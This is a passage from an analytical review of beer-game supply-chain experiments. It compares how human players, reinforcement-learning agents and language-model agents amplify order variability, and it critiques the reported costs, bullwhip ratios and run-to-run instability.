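Among the remaining 16 professionals, the factory's order variance was 2.3 times the retailer's, compared with 5.4 times for the students. Orders still became more variable in 75% of the comparisons between neighbouring tiers, and 15 of the 16 professionals gave the supply line too little weight. Four teams are too few to measure the difference between professionals and students precisely. The professionals were unpaid volunteers, and many already knew the game, so their steadier orders may be due as much to these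 factors as to their work experience.

A stronger objection is that the game differs from real management, where people have records, software and colleagues to consult. Sterman himself found it implausible that managers forget their own goods on order. He suggested that in real industries, the supply line they neglect is often their competitors'. A firm may know exactly how many machines it has ordered but not how much capacity its rivals are about to add.

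The average weight of 0.34 therefore does not estimate how much of its supply line a real firm counts. Any ordering system that uses inventory position counts all of it automatically. Beating the students is a reasonable first test for a language-model agent playing the same game, but a firm that already has such a system should compare a new agent with that system instead.

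## Simulations with programmed and trained agents

Software played the beer game about two decades before language models did. Early programs searched for good ordering rules, and later ones learned by trial and error. Unlike a student playing for the first time, a trained agent can practise for tens of thousands of games, and its designers can specify exactly what it should minimize. Its effect on the rest of the chain depends on the orders it can choose, the costs included in its objective and what the other tiers do while it learns.

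### Searching for a rule

In *Computers Play the Beer Game*, Kimbrough, Wu and Zhong (2002) used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random ordering rules, recombines those with lower costs, makes occasional random changes, and repeats. Every rule had the form "order x + k", where x is the order the tier has just received and k is a whole number from −31 to 31. The algorithm treated the four tiers' rules as one package and scored it by the team's total cost over 35 weeks.

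With the usual step in customer demand, the search settled on k = 0 for all four tiers within four generations. Each tier passed on the order it received, and costs were much lower than those of teams of MBA students and undergraduates. When customer demand varied randomly between 0 and 15 cases, the search found k = 1 for every tier. Orders were barely amplified, with a variance of 26.1 at the retailer and 26.9 at the factory. When delivery times were also random, the best rules found were x + 1 for three tiers and x + 2 for the distributor. They cost 2,555, compared with 7,463 for passing orders on unchanged.

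Kimbrough and colleagues concluded that their agents had eliminated the bullwhip effect, but the form of the agents' rules already made the effect impossible. Adding a constant to every order changes the average order but not the variance. A tier also could not overreact to a shortage, because its rule did not take its stock into account. The search could adjust how much each tier ordered on average but not how strongly it responded to events, so the result gives little reason to expect steady orders from an agent with more freedom.

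The rules would also fail in a longer game. If each tier orders one case more than its customer did, the factory makes four more cases a week than customers buy, and stock grows without limit, as Kimbrough and colleagues acknowledge. The rules pay off only because the starting stock is too low and the game ends before the surplus becomes expensive. In 100-week games, the search chose to order one extra case (k = 1) for only two of the four tiers, which halves the surplus.

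### One trained agent among three partners

Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, gave their agent much more information, covering its stock or backlog, supply line, incoming orders and deliveries over the last five or ten weeks. The agent then chose how much more or less to order than its customer had just ordered. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates the future cost of each order the agent could place now. During training, the agent usually picks the order with the lowest estimate, sometimes picks one at random, and corrects its estimates as it observes the actual costs.

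The agent ran one tier, and fixed formulas ran the other three. In some versions of the game, only the retailer pays for backlog. An agent at any other tier that minimized its own cost would then learn to order nothing, because stock costs it money and shortages do not. To prevent this, the researchers revised the agent's recorded costs after every practice game:

adjusted weekly cost = own weekly cost + β × average weekly cost of the other three tiers

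Changing the reward in this way to guide learning is known as reward shaping. The researchers set β by trial and error, testing values from 5 to 200. If β was too small, the agent considered only its own tier's costs, and if β was too large, it neglected them. The agent needed the other tiers' costs only during training, and used only local information when it played.

The benchmark was a team in which all four tiers used base-stock policies, which are order-up-to rules with fixed targets. In a small version of the game, where customers bought zero, one or two cases a week, the researchers could calculate the best targets. After up to 60,000 practice games, teams with one trained agent cost on average 2.3% more than the benchmark. In larger versions, the gap averaged 5.8% with normally distributed demand and 12.6% when demand was equally likely to be anything from zero to eight cases. Setting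 the benchmark's targets required knowing the pattern of demand, which the agent had to learn from experience.

Training helped more when the partners ordered like people. In the small game, a team using Sterman's rule at all four tiers had an average cost of 45.1. The table shows the team's cost when one tier switched to an order-up-to rule or a trained agent.

| Tier that switched | Order-up-to rule | Trained agent |
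|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 36.5 | 35.1 |
| Wholesaler | 33.3 | 25.7 |
| Distributor | 33.0 | 18.3 |
| Factory | 31.5 | 6.6 |

Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues found that a trained agent at the factory cut the team's cost by 85%. They state that they were interested in cost and not in the bullwhip effect, and they report no order variances, so the result does not show that the agent steadied anyone's orders. The agent may have saved the team money by shipping less than its partners asked for, because the factory paid nothing for shortages and the partners were carrying far too much stock. The wholesaler and distributor each held more than five cases on average, at a storage cost of 2 per case, although customers bought only about one a week.

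### Several agents learning at once

If four separate firms each train an agent at the same time, every agent has to learn about partners that are also changing. This difficulty did not arise with either method, because the genetic algorithm adjusted all four rules together and the deep Q-network's partners used fixed formulas.

Suppose the retailer's agent orders erratically at first, so the wholesaler's agent learns to keep a lot of stock. Deliveries become reliable, and the retailer's agent learns to place small, regular orders. The wholesaler no longer needs so much stock, but its agent's cost estimates still reflect the earlier erratic orders. When the agent eventually corrects them and cuts its stock, deliveries become less reliable and the retailer's agent has to adjust again. Kotecha and del Rio Chanona (2024) explain in *Leveraging Graph Neural Networks and Multi-Agent Reinforcement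 Learning for Inventory Control* that this moving-target problem removes the usual guarantee that learning will settle down. That guarantee requires the same order in the same situation to keep leading to the same range of results.

A common remedy is to share information during training but not afterwards. Many learning agents have two parts, an actor that chooses orders and a critic that estimates how well things will go from a given situation. The actor improves by comparing the results of its orders with the critic's estimates. In centralized training, the critic receives the stock, backlogs and orders of every tier. If the wholesaler's costs rise because the retailer has changed its ordering, the critic's inputs include that change, so its estimates can account for it. The actor receives only its own tier's information, so after training each firm can run its actor without the critic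 or other firms' data.

Sharing more information can lower profit. Kotecha and del Rio Chanona simulated supply networks with 6 to 24 agents, all rewarded for the profit of the whole network. Agents that shared a critic with access to every agent's data earned less than agents with their own critics and only local data, and the gap widened as the network grew. The shared critic has to process more data in a larger network. It also gives every agent the same feedback, which makes it hard to determine how much each agent's order contributed.

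Their best method condensed the network's data into a short summary and added random noise to the critic's estimates, which discourages agents from overfitting to the training games. It matched or beat the other learning methods. On average, it earned about as much profit as a well-tuned fixed rule, and its profit varied less from game to game.

Each period, these agents set a stock level that would trigger an order and a target to order up to, rather than choosing order quantities directly. Waiting for a trigger is a form of batching, so a profitable network of such agents could still send very uneven orders to its factories. The study reports profit, backlog and stock, but not order variance.

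*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Echelon Inventory Management* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines the bullwhip effect. Its training method updates the agents one after another, so each update can allow for the changes already made. These agents had lower costs and a weaker bullwhip effect than agents trained by single-agent methods without shared information. Costs were lowest when each agent minimized a mixture of its own cost and the whole system's, rather than either alone. The system's total may be a poor training signal because it depends on everyone's orders, whereas an agent's own costs more closely reflect its own decisions. Long and colleagues have since trained language models on whole-chain cost.

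### Whether trained agents amplify demand

Jiang and colleagues compared their language models in the beer game with two kinds of trained agent and a simple demand-tracking rule. Orders became more variable upstream, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect, both with independently trained agents and with agents that had a centralized critic. Chance alone would rarely produce such a consistent pattern (p < 0.001 in each case). With the demand-tracking rule, the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.37).

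Centralized training did not prevent amplification in this experiment, perhaps because each agent was still rewarded for its own tier's profit, even when the critic had data from the whole chain. Such data can help an agent predict its partners, but it gives the agent no incentive to keep its orders to a supplier steady. Unlike the demand-tracking rule, both kinds of trained agent also gave goods on order too little weight compared with stock (p < 0.001 with independent training and p = 0.021 with a centralized critic). People make the same mistake, but human psychology is evidently not its only source.

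These p-values measure only how consistent the amplification was. Jiang and colleagues do not report its size for the trained agents, so the results don't show whether those agents would be better or worse customers than people.

The demand-tracking rule's good result is also surprising. The rule orders up to a target based on a moving average, and the formulas of Chen and colleagues predict that such a rule will amplify demand. It may have done better than predicted because it limits the size of each order and averages what a tier has shipped, not what its customers ordered, so it misses part of any surge during a shortage. The games also lasted only 20 weeks, and the lack of a significant effect does not prove that there was none. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that training alone makes an agent steadier than a formula.

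Designers can reward an agent directly for keeping its orders steady. Rozhkov, Alyamovskaya and Zakhodiakin (2025), in *The beer game bullwhip effect mitigation*, trained an agent to keep both costs and order variance low. The agent outperformed order-up-to rules, reduced the bullwhip effect, and tended to choose from a narrower range of orders. The bullwhip effect also fell when only one tier used the agent, so a firm may not have to wait for its partners to adopt the same system. But a firm that already orders up to a fixed target would have little amplification of its own to remove.

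A supply chain can earn higher profits without having steadier orders. In *Collaborating in a competitive world*, Wang, Wang and Sobey (2025) simulated a retailer and a factory that set prices as well as order quantities. When demand was high, the more profitable of their two learning methods produced a profit of 2,406 per game with a single policy running both firms, and 1,891 with a separate agent for each. However, only the separate agents mitigated the bullwhip effect.

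The single policy kept the retailer's stock at an average of 18.9 units, just below the maximum of 19. This made sense because running one unit short cost the retailer 140, while storing a unit cost 0.2. The experiment is weak evidence about longer chains because it had only two tiers and goods arrived by the next period, without the beer game's long delays.

### Different demand and different partners

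Most of these studies tested agents under the conditions in which they had trained. Kotecha and del Rio Chanona also tested agents that had trained with average demand of five units per period at averages from three to seven. When demand was lower than in training, the agents overstocked and earned less than they could have. When it was higher, backlogs grew. Profits varied about as much from game to game as before, which the researchers interpret as a sign of robustness. But average demand stayed constant within each game, so the test doesn't show how the agents would respond to a sudden jump like the one in the beer game.

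The effect of changing an agent's partners is harder to assess. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues adapted trained agents to new conditions by keeping part of the neural network and retraining the rest, which was about 17 times faster than training from scratch. After a change in costs, demand and the range of possible orders, teams with adapted agents had costs 17.4% higher than the order-up-to benchmark, compared with 4.8% higher for agents trained from scratch. When the partners also switched to Sterman's rule, teams with adapted agents had costs 38% lower than teams with an order-up-to rule in the same position.

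All of the adapted agents had practised with their new partners before the test. In a real supply chain, a supplier could replace its ordering software without telling its customers, whose agents would then face unfamiliar behaviour with no chance to practise. These experiments do not show what would happen to orders in that case.

Retraining also requires data or a realistic simulator, and centralized training requires information about every tier, which firms that compete or bargain with one another may not want to share. *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues, 2024) describes a "cold start" problem, in which a new agent knows nothing and needs a lot of experience before it becomes useful. Small firms often lack the data to provide that experience. Language models are attractive partly because they can start placing orders from written instructions, without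 practice in the chain they are joining.

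## Beer-game experiments with language models: do they amplify demand?

In most published tests, language models amplify demand, but reported bullwhip ratios range from below one to more than 50,000. Some agents that amplify demand still run the chain at a lower cost than most student teams.

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) traces this research to InvAgent, a system of several language-model agents that Quan and Liu tested in the beer game in 2024. Later studies used different models, demand patterns, instructions and sometimes rules, so their results need some conversion before they can be compared.

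### Costs compared with student teams

Long and colleagues assigned a separate copy of the same model to each of the four tiers, and the copies shared no information. They compared the model with Georgia Tech students who had played the same game in class. The table gives average total costs over 20 weeks, and the last column shows how many of the 11 student teams spent less than the model.

| Model | Average cost | Compared with the student mean ($3,207) | Student teams that spent less |
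|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | $11,743 | 266% more | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | 121% more | 9 of 11 |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | 33% less | 7 of 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $2,080 | 35% less | 7 of 11 |
| Best small model | $728 | 77% less | 1 of 11 |

GPT-5 mini spent less than the four student teams that lost control of their orders and more than the other seven. Those four teams spent between $4,733 and $8,785, and the other seven spent between $696 and $2,025. GPT-5 mini spent a third less than the students' mean, but no team's spending was close to that mean. The median team spent $1,735, 19% less than GPT-5 mini.

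Long and colleagues also excluded a twelfth team, which had spent $208,920. Including it would make the students' mean about six times as large but raise the median only to $1,880. A comparison of means therefore depends heavily on which extreme results the researchers include.

The results of the 25-week games are similar, although only six student teams remain after another exclusion. The paper gives their mean cost as $6,739, but the six listed costs average $6,239, with a median of $3,528. GPT-5 mini ($3,927) and Llama 4 Maverick ($4,026) again beat the mean but not the median. The best small model spent $1,585, almost the same as the best student team, so it beat both the student mean and the student median.

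The paper is inconsistent about which model achieved the 77% saving. The main text names Qwen-3 4B, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The appendix lists the $728 behind that percentage under Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, an older model without such training. Long and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability matters more than anything else a firm can choose, but if the appendix is right, the agent with the lowest costs in the 20-week games was not a reasoning model. The move from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, which cut costs by 70%, still supports their conclusion.

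Other details call for some caution. The appendix lists the same cost, $7,093, for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, which may be a copying error. According to the text, many older models incurred about ten times the costs that people did, but the most expensive one in the appendix incurred 3.7 times the student mean. Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

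Students are also a lenient standard. A simple ordering rule with Sterman's best settings cost $204 over 36 weeks, with the same prices and step in demand. The delays in the two games differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that even $728 over 20 weeks could be reduced.

*LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with simple rules in 12-week games with five demand patterns. The full-size DeepSeek-R1 had lower costs than both an order-up-to rule and a demand-tracking rule in four of the five. With constant demand, its cost was 187, compared with 296 for the order-up-to rule and 360 for the demand-tracking rule. With seasonal demand, both rules had lower costs than the model. However, the order-up-to rule was a weak benchmark because its target equalled each tier's production capacity (20 cases) instead of depending on expected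 demand and the lead time, and a firm would rarely set its target that way.

### Amplification with steady demand

Long and colleagues describe a pronounced bullwhip effect in older models and a weaker one in newer models. However, they publish costs rather than average bullwhip ratios, and low costs do not show that orders are steady.

Jiang and colleagues measured the variance of orders in 32 games of 20 weeks for each team, reusing Croson and Donohue's random demand of zero to eight cases a week. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 served as the weaker reasoners, and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 as the stronger ones. Dividing the published order variances by the demand variance of 6.67 gives approximate bullwhip ratios, averaged over all four tiers.

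| Team | Mean ratio | Median ratio | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 751 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 487 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.8 | 3.5 | 642 |
| GPT-5 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 567 |
| Croson and Donohue's students | 4.9 | 2.6 | – |

Within each model family, the stronger reasoner had steadier orders and lower costs: 35% lower with DeepSeek and 12% lower with GPT. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the two strongest models converged on a near-optimal strategy, but the models' ratios do not fit that conclusion, because the lowest-cost rule for this demand has a ratio of one. On average, the strongest models amplified demand about as much as the students did.

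Orders also became more variable upstream in all four teams (p < 0.001). Jiang and colleagues report that variance "increased by" 82% and 80% for the two DeepSeek teams and by 74% for both GPT teams. They give no baseline, so the size of the increase is hard to establish and the percentages should not be read as bullwhip ratios. If 82% is the average increase from one tier to the next, the factory's orders had about six times the variance of the retailer's, close to the factor of 5.4 among Croson and Donohue's students. If it is the increase over the whole chain, the factor is only 1.8.

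It is also unclear whether the agents knew the demand distribution. Jiang and colleagues describe it as known, which would rule out forecasting as a reason for amplification. The prompts they print give each agent its own stock, backlog, incoming order and arriving deliveries, but do not state the distribution. If the agents never received it, they had to estimate demand from the orders they saw, and some amplification was a reasonable response.

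Forecasting is only part of the explanation, because the agents also neglected goods on order. In every team, with or without stronger reasoners, they gave these goods less weight than stock (p < 0.001). Sterman found the same mistake in people.

Jiang and colleagues also tested mixed teams, placing one strong reasoner among three weak ones and moving it from tier to tier. As the retailer, it made the chain somewhat more stable. At any other tier, it lowered its own costs but raised the variance of orders and the total cost of the chain above those of an all-weak team. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the stronger agent applied its extra reasoning to distorted local information and so overreacted more strongly. It may also have protected itself at its partners' expense. They report no significance test for this comparison, and orders varied greatly from game to game, so the finding needs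 to be replicated. If it holds, a firm in the middle of a chain could lower its own costs by upgrading its procurement agent but make the chain less stable.

Zhang and colleagues tested 11 older models without reasoning training and also found that upstream agents could destabilize a chain even when the downstream agents were responding sensibly. This kind of failure can't be seen in an average over the four tiers.

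Zhao and colleagues found amplification in all five of the 2024 and 2025 models they tested. They divide the standard deviation of one tier's orders by that of the tier below, so their figures have to be squared to compare them with bullwhip ratios, which use variances. The worst model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had ratios of 19.2 and 28.6, which correspond to variance ratios of about 370 and 820. Ratios this large can arise because upstream orders vary wildly or because downstream orders barely vary, and the ratio alone doesn't distinguish the two.

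Gemini had done best on a simpler problem, in which a seller chooses how much to stock for a single day. Most of the models were biased towards ordering close to average demand, as people are, but Gemini was not. In the beer game, however, Gemini had the highest average cost of the five models, at 30.4 per period compared with 14.7 for DeepSeek-V3. A firm that tests procurement agents only on isolated stocking decisions could therefore choose the one that does worst in a supply chain.

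### Ordering in batches

An agent can amplify demand without ignoring its supply line. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) found a different behavior in three small, recent reasoning models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna.

The game adapts a classroom exercise about running a factory. Its four companies are a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier that makes the product. Customers buy 12 units a period, give or take three, and an order normally takes three periods to arrive. Each company starts with 24 units and $2,500, cannot borrow, and can order at most one truckload of 60 units at a time. Customers who find the shelf empty leave, so there is no backlog. A company that fills less than 90% of the units ordered from it is disqualified. Games last 12 periods.

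Amar compared the models with two fixed rules. The pass-through rule copies each incoming order, and the order-up-to rule uses a smoothing weight of 0.2 and a safety stock of 12 units. The table gives average bullwhip ratios, measured against customer demand, over three games without disruptions.

| Agents | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier | Share of orders that were zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
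| Pass-through | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0% |
| Order-up-to rule | 5.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 40.9 | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 30.0 | 65.1 | 130.4 | 47% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 52.4 | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 13.1 | 60% |

In another set of games, a fire stopped the supplier's production for three periods. Across both sets, the models' ratios ranged from 7 to 25 at the retailer and from 13 to 179 at the supplier.

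All three models amplified demand far more than pass-through. DeepSeek's ratios were also higher than the order-up-to rule's at every tier, but GLM's were lower at the distributor and the factory, and Luna's were lower at the factory and the supplier. A firm that replaced this particular rule with a language model would therefore not necessarily send its suppliers more erratic orders. The ranking of the models is unreliable, because reruns of identical games changed some ratios more than tenfold.

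The order-up-to rule's ratio at the retailer is 5.8, whereas the formula of Chen and colleagues gives about 3.3 for a smoothing weight of 0.2 and a target of four periods' demand. The most likely reason for the gap is that the game is short. With only 12 orders, one large order to correct the starting stock has a big effect on the variance. This affects the models' ratios too, so comparing them with the rule's ratio is more informative than looking at the absolute numbers.

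Much of the models' amplification came from batching. Amar gives this series of orders as typical of Luna in the retailer's role:

0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12, 0

The orders add up to 126 units, or 10.5 a period, which is close to what customers bought, but the variance of the orders is about 91. Customer purchases stayed around three units from the average, so their variance can hardly be more than nine. This one series therefore has a bullwhip ratio of at least ten.

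The explanations that the models wrote with their orders suggest how this happens. Typically, the model makes a yes-or-no judgement that stock and incoming shipments should cover demand. As long as it expects them to, it orders nothing, and its inventory position falls by a full period's sales each period. When it no longer expects them to, it has several periods of sales to replace, so it places one or more large orders and then waits again. An order-up-to rule, by contrast, normally orders about one period's sales every period.

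Unlike the forgetful agent in the first worked example, the batching agent takes account of goods on the way, and its orders cover demand over time. The models also filled, on average, between 96% and 100% of customer orders in both sets of games. The batching causes trouble for the distributor, which receives no orders for two periods and then two orders for 24 units, and has to guess whether business has collapsed or doubled.

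None of the usual reasons for firms to batch orders, such as the price of a truck, applied in this game. Orders carried no fixed cost, and the truckload was an upper limit with no minimum. Extra stock was cheap, since storing a unit cost $1 per period, while the retailer earned $20 on each unit sold and too many missed sales meant disqualification. That could justify keeping a lot of stock, but a company can do that and still order evenly. Batching also seems to have hurt results. In five of six comparisons, the chain as a whole ended with less money and stock under the language models than under the fixed rules.

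Technical failures cannot explain the zero orders. The game counted a failed model call as an order of zero, but only seven of DeepSeek's 288 calls and one of Luna's failed in the games reported here.

Batching does not fully explain the amplification either. GLM skipped ordering about as rarely as the order-up-to rule did, yet its supplier had a ratio of 52. Luna batched the most, but its ratio hardly grew between the retailer and the supplier. Perhaps a company that orders in its own large lots replaces the pattern of orders it receives instead of magnifying it, but three games per model are too few to test this.

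### The effect of a sentence in the prompt

A fixed rule's behaviour depends on its settings. A language-model agent's behaviour can depend on how someone phrases its job.

Wang and colleagues gave the same agents three attitudes to risk in a 24-week beer game. Customer demand again varied between zero and eight cases, and only the retailer knew that. Risk-averse agents put secure supply first, risk-neutral agents balanced the costs of stock and backlog, and risk-seeking agents kept stock low and accepted some shortages. The table shows how much each tier amplified the variance of demand.

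| Attitude | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.93 | 4.8 | 13.8 | 109 |
| Risk-seeking | 1.5 | 6.1 | 20.4 | 246 |
| Risk-averse | 6.1 | 74.4 | 2,389 | 54,216 |

The risk attitude changed the factory's figure by a factor of about 500. If the figures are relative to customer demand, as they appear to be, the risk-averse factory's orders had a standard deviation of around 600 cases. Each tier could produce only 20 cases a week, so the agents were ordering quantities that the chain could not produce, and nothing in their instructions prompted them to check their orders against capacity.

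The exact number means little because a few enormous orders can produce it. The direction of the effect matters more because firms are most likely to write cautious instructions. A purchasing manager who tells an agent never to run out of stock is giving it something close to the risk-averse version. Every tier then adds its own safety margin to orders that already contain the margins of the tiers below.

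Long and colleagues tried a subtler change, replacing the goal of minimizing total costs with "minimize the weighted average of backlog and holding costs", which means nearly the same thing. GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44%. They describe the effect on more advanced models as negligible, but in their appendix the new wording raised GPT-5 mini's costs by 22% and the best small model's by 70%, and lowered Llama 4 Maverick's by 15%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since costs vary widely between identical games, but the figures do not support the view that newer models are insensitive to wording.

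### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Long and colleagues measured the chain's total cost, while Jiang and colleagues and Amar also measured how much orders varied. An agent can do well on cost and badly on variability if it keeps enough stock to absorb its partners' swings. The rest of the disagreement must come from the models or the games, which differed in several ways at once.

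| Study | Customer demand | Unfilled orders | Supply line in the prompt | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | One step, from 4 to 8 | Backlog | Optional | "Your total supply chain costs" |
| Jiang and colleagues | Random, 0 to 8 | Backlog | Arriving deliveries | Minimize "the cost" |
| Amar | Random, around 12 | Lost sales | Own state and six periods of history | Own final cash and stock |

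The demand pattern is one plausible cause. In the single-step game, customer demand stays constant after week 5, so an agent that avoids overreacting for a few weeks can settle into steady orders. Random demand gives the agent a new reason to change its order every week. How much the agent knows also matters. Amar's retailer received a forecast range for the next period, but the companies upstream did not.

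The treatment of unfilled orders probably explains less. With a backlog, an agent has a growing number of old orders to fill, which encourages the kind of panic buying seen in the original beer game. With lost sales, unfilled orders are dropped and the agent has nothing to catch up on. But Amar found large ratios without any backlog, so panic over unfilled orders cannot be the only source of amplification.

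There is only weak evidence that agents order more steadily when the prompt lists everything on order. The models in Amar's game mentioned incoming shipments but still batched their orders, and Long and colleagues found that information about the supply line helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

The goals are harder to compare because two of them are ambiguous. An agent told to minimize "your total supply chain costs" could reasonably consider the costs of only its own tier or of all four. Amar's companies clearly pursued their own interests. An agent that does so has no reason to avoid placing a sudden large order with its supplier, as long as the goods arrive.

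Differences between models are clearest within a single study, where the game stays the same and only the model changes. Both Long and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues found that newer or stronger reasoning models usually did better. Amar used recent but small models and set their reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, to low. Larger models or more reasoning might have produced steadier orders in the same game, but Amar did not test either.

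Two very similar experiments can produce different results. Wang and colleagues' risk-neutral agents and Jiang and colleagues' DeepSeek teams faced the same random demand with the same costs and starting stock, and the two studies share authors. Yet the ratio, averaged over the four tiers, was 32 in one study and between 4 and 6 in the other. The games differed in length and production limits, but neither difference obviously explains so large a gap.

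Most of the models in these experiments, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, are now out of date. The failures of GPT-4o mini in particular are poor evidence about an agent that a firm would install today. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 are closer to current practice but also have successors. Amar's three models are the most recent with published ratios for every tier, and the whole pilot cost less than a dollar. Models this cheap may stay relevant after stronger ones exist, because a firm that reorders thousands of products every day has a reason to use the cheapest agent that seems to work.

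## Repeated runs with the same demand: instability from the agents' own decisions

Given the same demand, a fixed rule places the same orders in every run, but a language-model agent may not. One different order changes the stock and deliveries the agent sees in later weeks, as well as the demand its supplier sees. Orders and stock levels can therefore increasingly differ between two runs with the same customer demand.

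Long and colleagues measured this drift by playing one game many times with the same model, prompt and customer demand. For each tier and week, they calculated the agent's run-to-run variance, which is how much its order varied between repeats. They use the term agent bullwhip for growth in this variance, either from tier to tier within a week or from week to week at a single tier. They compare each tier with the one below it rather than with customers, whose demand has no run-to-run variance.

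The ordinary bullwhip ratio measures how much ordering amplifies variation in demand, not how much orders differ between runs with the same demand. An order-up-to rule can amplify demand variation enormously and still have no run-to-run variance, because it places the same orders whenever demand is the same.

### Separating demand from decisions

When demand differs between runs as well, the total variance of a tier's orders in a given week has two parts:

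total variance = variance of the average order across demand patterns + average run-to-run variance within each demand pattern

The first term is the demand part and the second is the decision part. Suppose demand is equally likely to be quiet or busy, and a wholesaler's agent is run twice at each demand level. With quiet demand, it orders 6 cases in one run and 10 in the other. With busy demand, it orders 10 and 22. The average orders are 8 and 16, and the variance of these averages, 16, is the demand part. The variances between runs are 4 and 36, and their average, 20, is the decision part. The two parts add up to 36, which is the variance of all four orders.

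Long and colleagues call the upstream growth of the decision part the decision bullwhip. If every run has the same demand, the demand part is zero and all of the agent bullwhip is decision bullwhip. Smoother forecasts and shared sales data mainly reduce the demand part, and do not stop an agent from making different decisions in the same situation.

### Thirty repeats of one game

Long and colleagues ran the 25-week beer game 30 times with each model. The standard deviation of total cost was between 26% and 52% of the mean, and the worst runs cost about twice the average. If costs followed a bell curve, 30 runs of a model at the upper end of that range would typically include one this bad. For a model at the lower end, such a run would be an extreme outlier, almost four standard deviations above the mean.

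The 20-week games allow a comparison between older and newer models.

| Model | Average cost | Standard deviation | Share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $891 | 13% |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $906 | 42% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $2,080 | $956 | 46% |

The chain's cost varied between runs by nearly the same dollar amount with all three models. The newer models look much less reliable in percentage terms because their average costs were lower. Switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini made the chain much cheaper to run but did not make its cost easier to predict. However, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested AI agents on four tasks unrelated to supply chains and found that higher-scoring configurations varied less between runs.

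The student teams' costs varied even more, with a standard deviation of about 90% of the mean in both the 20-week and the 25-week games. But each team consisted of different people, so this figure mostly reflects differences between people, while the models' figures show how much the same agent varies between runs. The student data can't show this because no team played the same game 30 times without learning from it.

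In 30 runs with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 were almost the same every time. The wholesaler's orders differed noticeably between runs, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The spread at a single tier, such as the distributor, also grew over the course of the game, even though the agents had more experience of it in later weeks.

The step in customer demand could have caused this if the agents overreacted to it in some runs but not others. Long and colleagues therefore also tested constant demand of four cases a week, and the instability remained, with the agents' decisions still differing between runs. People also failed to keep orders steady in Croson and colleagues' constant-demand game, although those players had an obvious reason to distrust their teammates.

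### Why voting did not help

A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question several times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per order, but the runs still differed widely and extreme orders still occurred. They concluded that the instability comes from a poor ordering policy, not random sampling.

This conclusion goes too far. If a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, every run would be identical, however bad its policy was. Differences between runs must therefore start with some randomness, which voting might fail to remove for at least two reasons.

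Taking a vote among a model's repeated answers is unreliable when two answers are almost equally likely. Suppose a model facing a certain backlog orders 8 cases 55% of the time and 16 cases 45% of the time. A vote over 10 answers still chooses 16 about 38% of the time, and a vote over 100 chooses it about 16% of the time. Voting reduces the variance of the order by only 5% with 10 answers and by a little under half with 100. Averaging the answers would work much better, cutting the variance to a tenth with 10 answers and to a hundredth with 100. Long and colleagues tested votes but not averages.

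Alternatively, the policy may magnify small differences. The forgetful agent in the first worked example had a policy like this, and each of its swings was larger than the last. If two runs of such an agent differ by one case early on, the gap keeps growing until orders reach zero and cannot fall further. Voting can shrink or delay the first difference, but the gap still grows afterward. This behavior matches the faults Long and colleagues describe in untrained models, which overreact to backlogs and neglect goods on order.

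Both explanations partly support their view. A model that handled the problem well would rarely vary between ordering 8 cases and 16, and it would correct small differences instead of magnifying them. Long and colleagues also made the model much steadier by retraining it, which shows that changing the policy helps. But retraining may also have made the model's answers less random, so this result does not separate the two causes. A more direct test would be to give the model the same situation many times, measure how much its answers vary, and then repeat the game with averaged orders.

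Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, may not make its runs identical. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at software tasks. Even at a temperature of zero, an agent's score had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points between runs.

### How an ordering error travels upstream

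Long and colleagues also proved a theorem about how decision noise grows. In their model, every tier uses an order-up-to rule with a smoothed forecast, as in the formulas of Chen and colleagues, but a random error shifts each tier's target every week. The error could represent a temporary increase in caution or a different interpretation of the same numbers.

Suppose the retailer's target is one case too high for a single week, so it orders one case too many. The next week its target is back to normal, but the extra case is still in its inventory position, so it orders one case too few. The wholesaler cannot tell that the extra case was an error, so it raises its demand forecast, then lowers it when the smaller order arrives. With a target of three weeks' demand and a smoothing weight of 0.2, the error grows as follows.

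| Tier | First change in orders | Change one week later |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wholesaler | +1.6 | −1.7 |
| Distributor | +2.6 | −2.9 |
| Factory | +4.1 | −5.0 |

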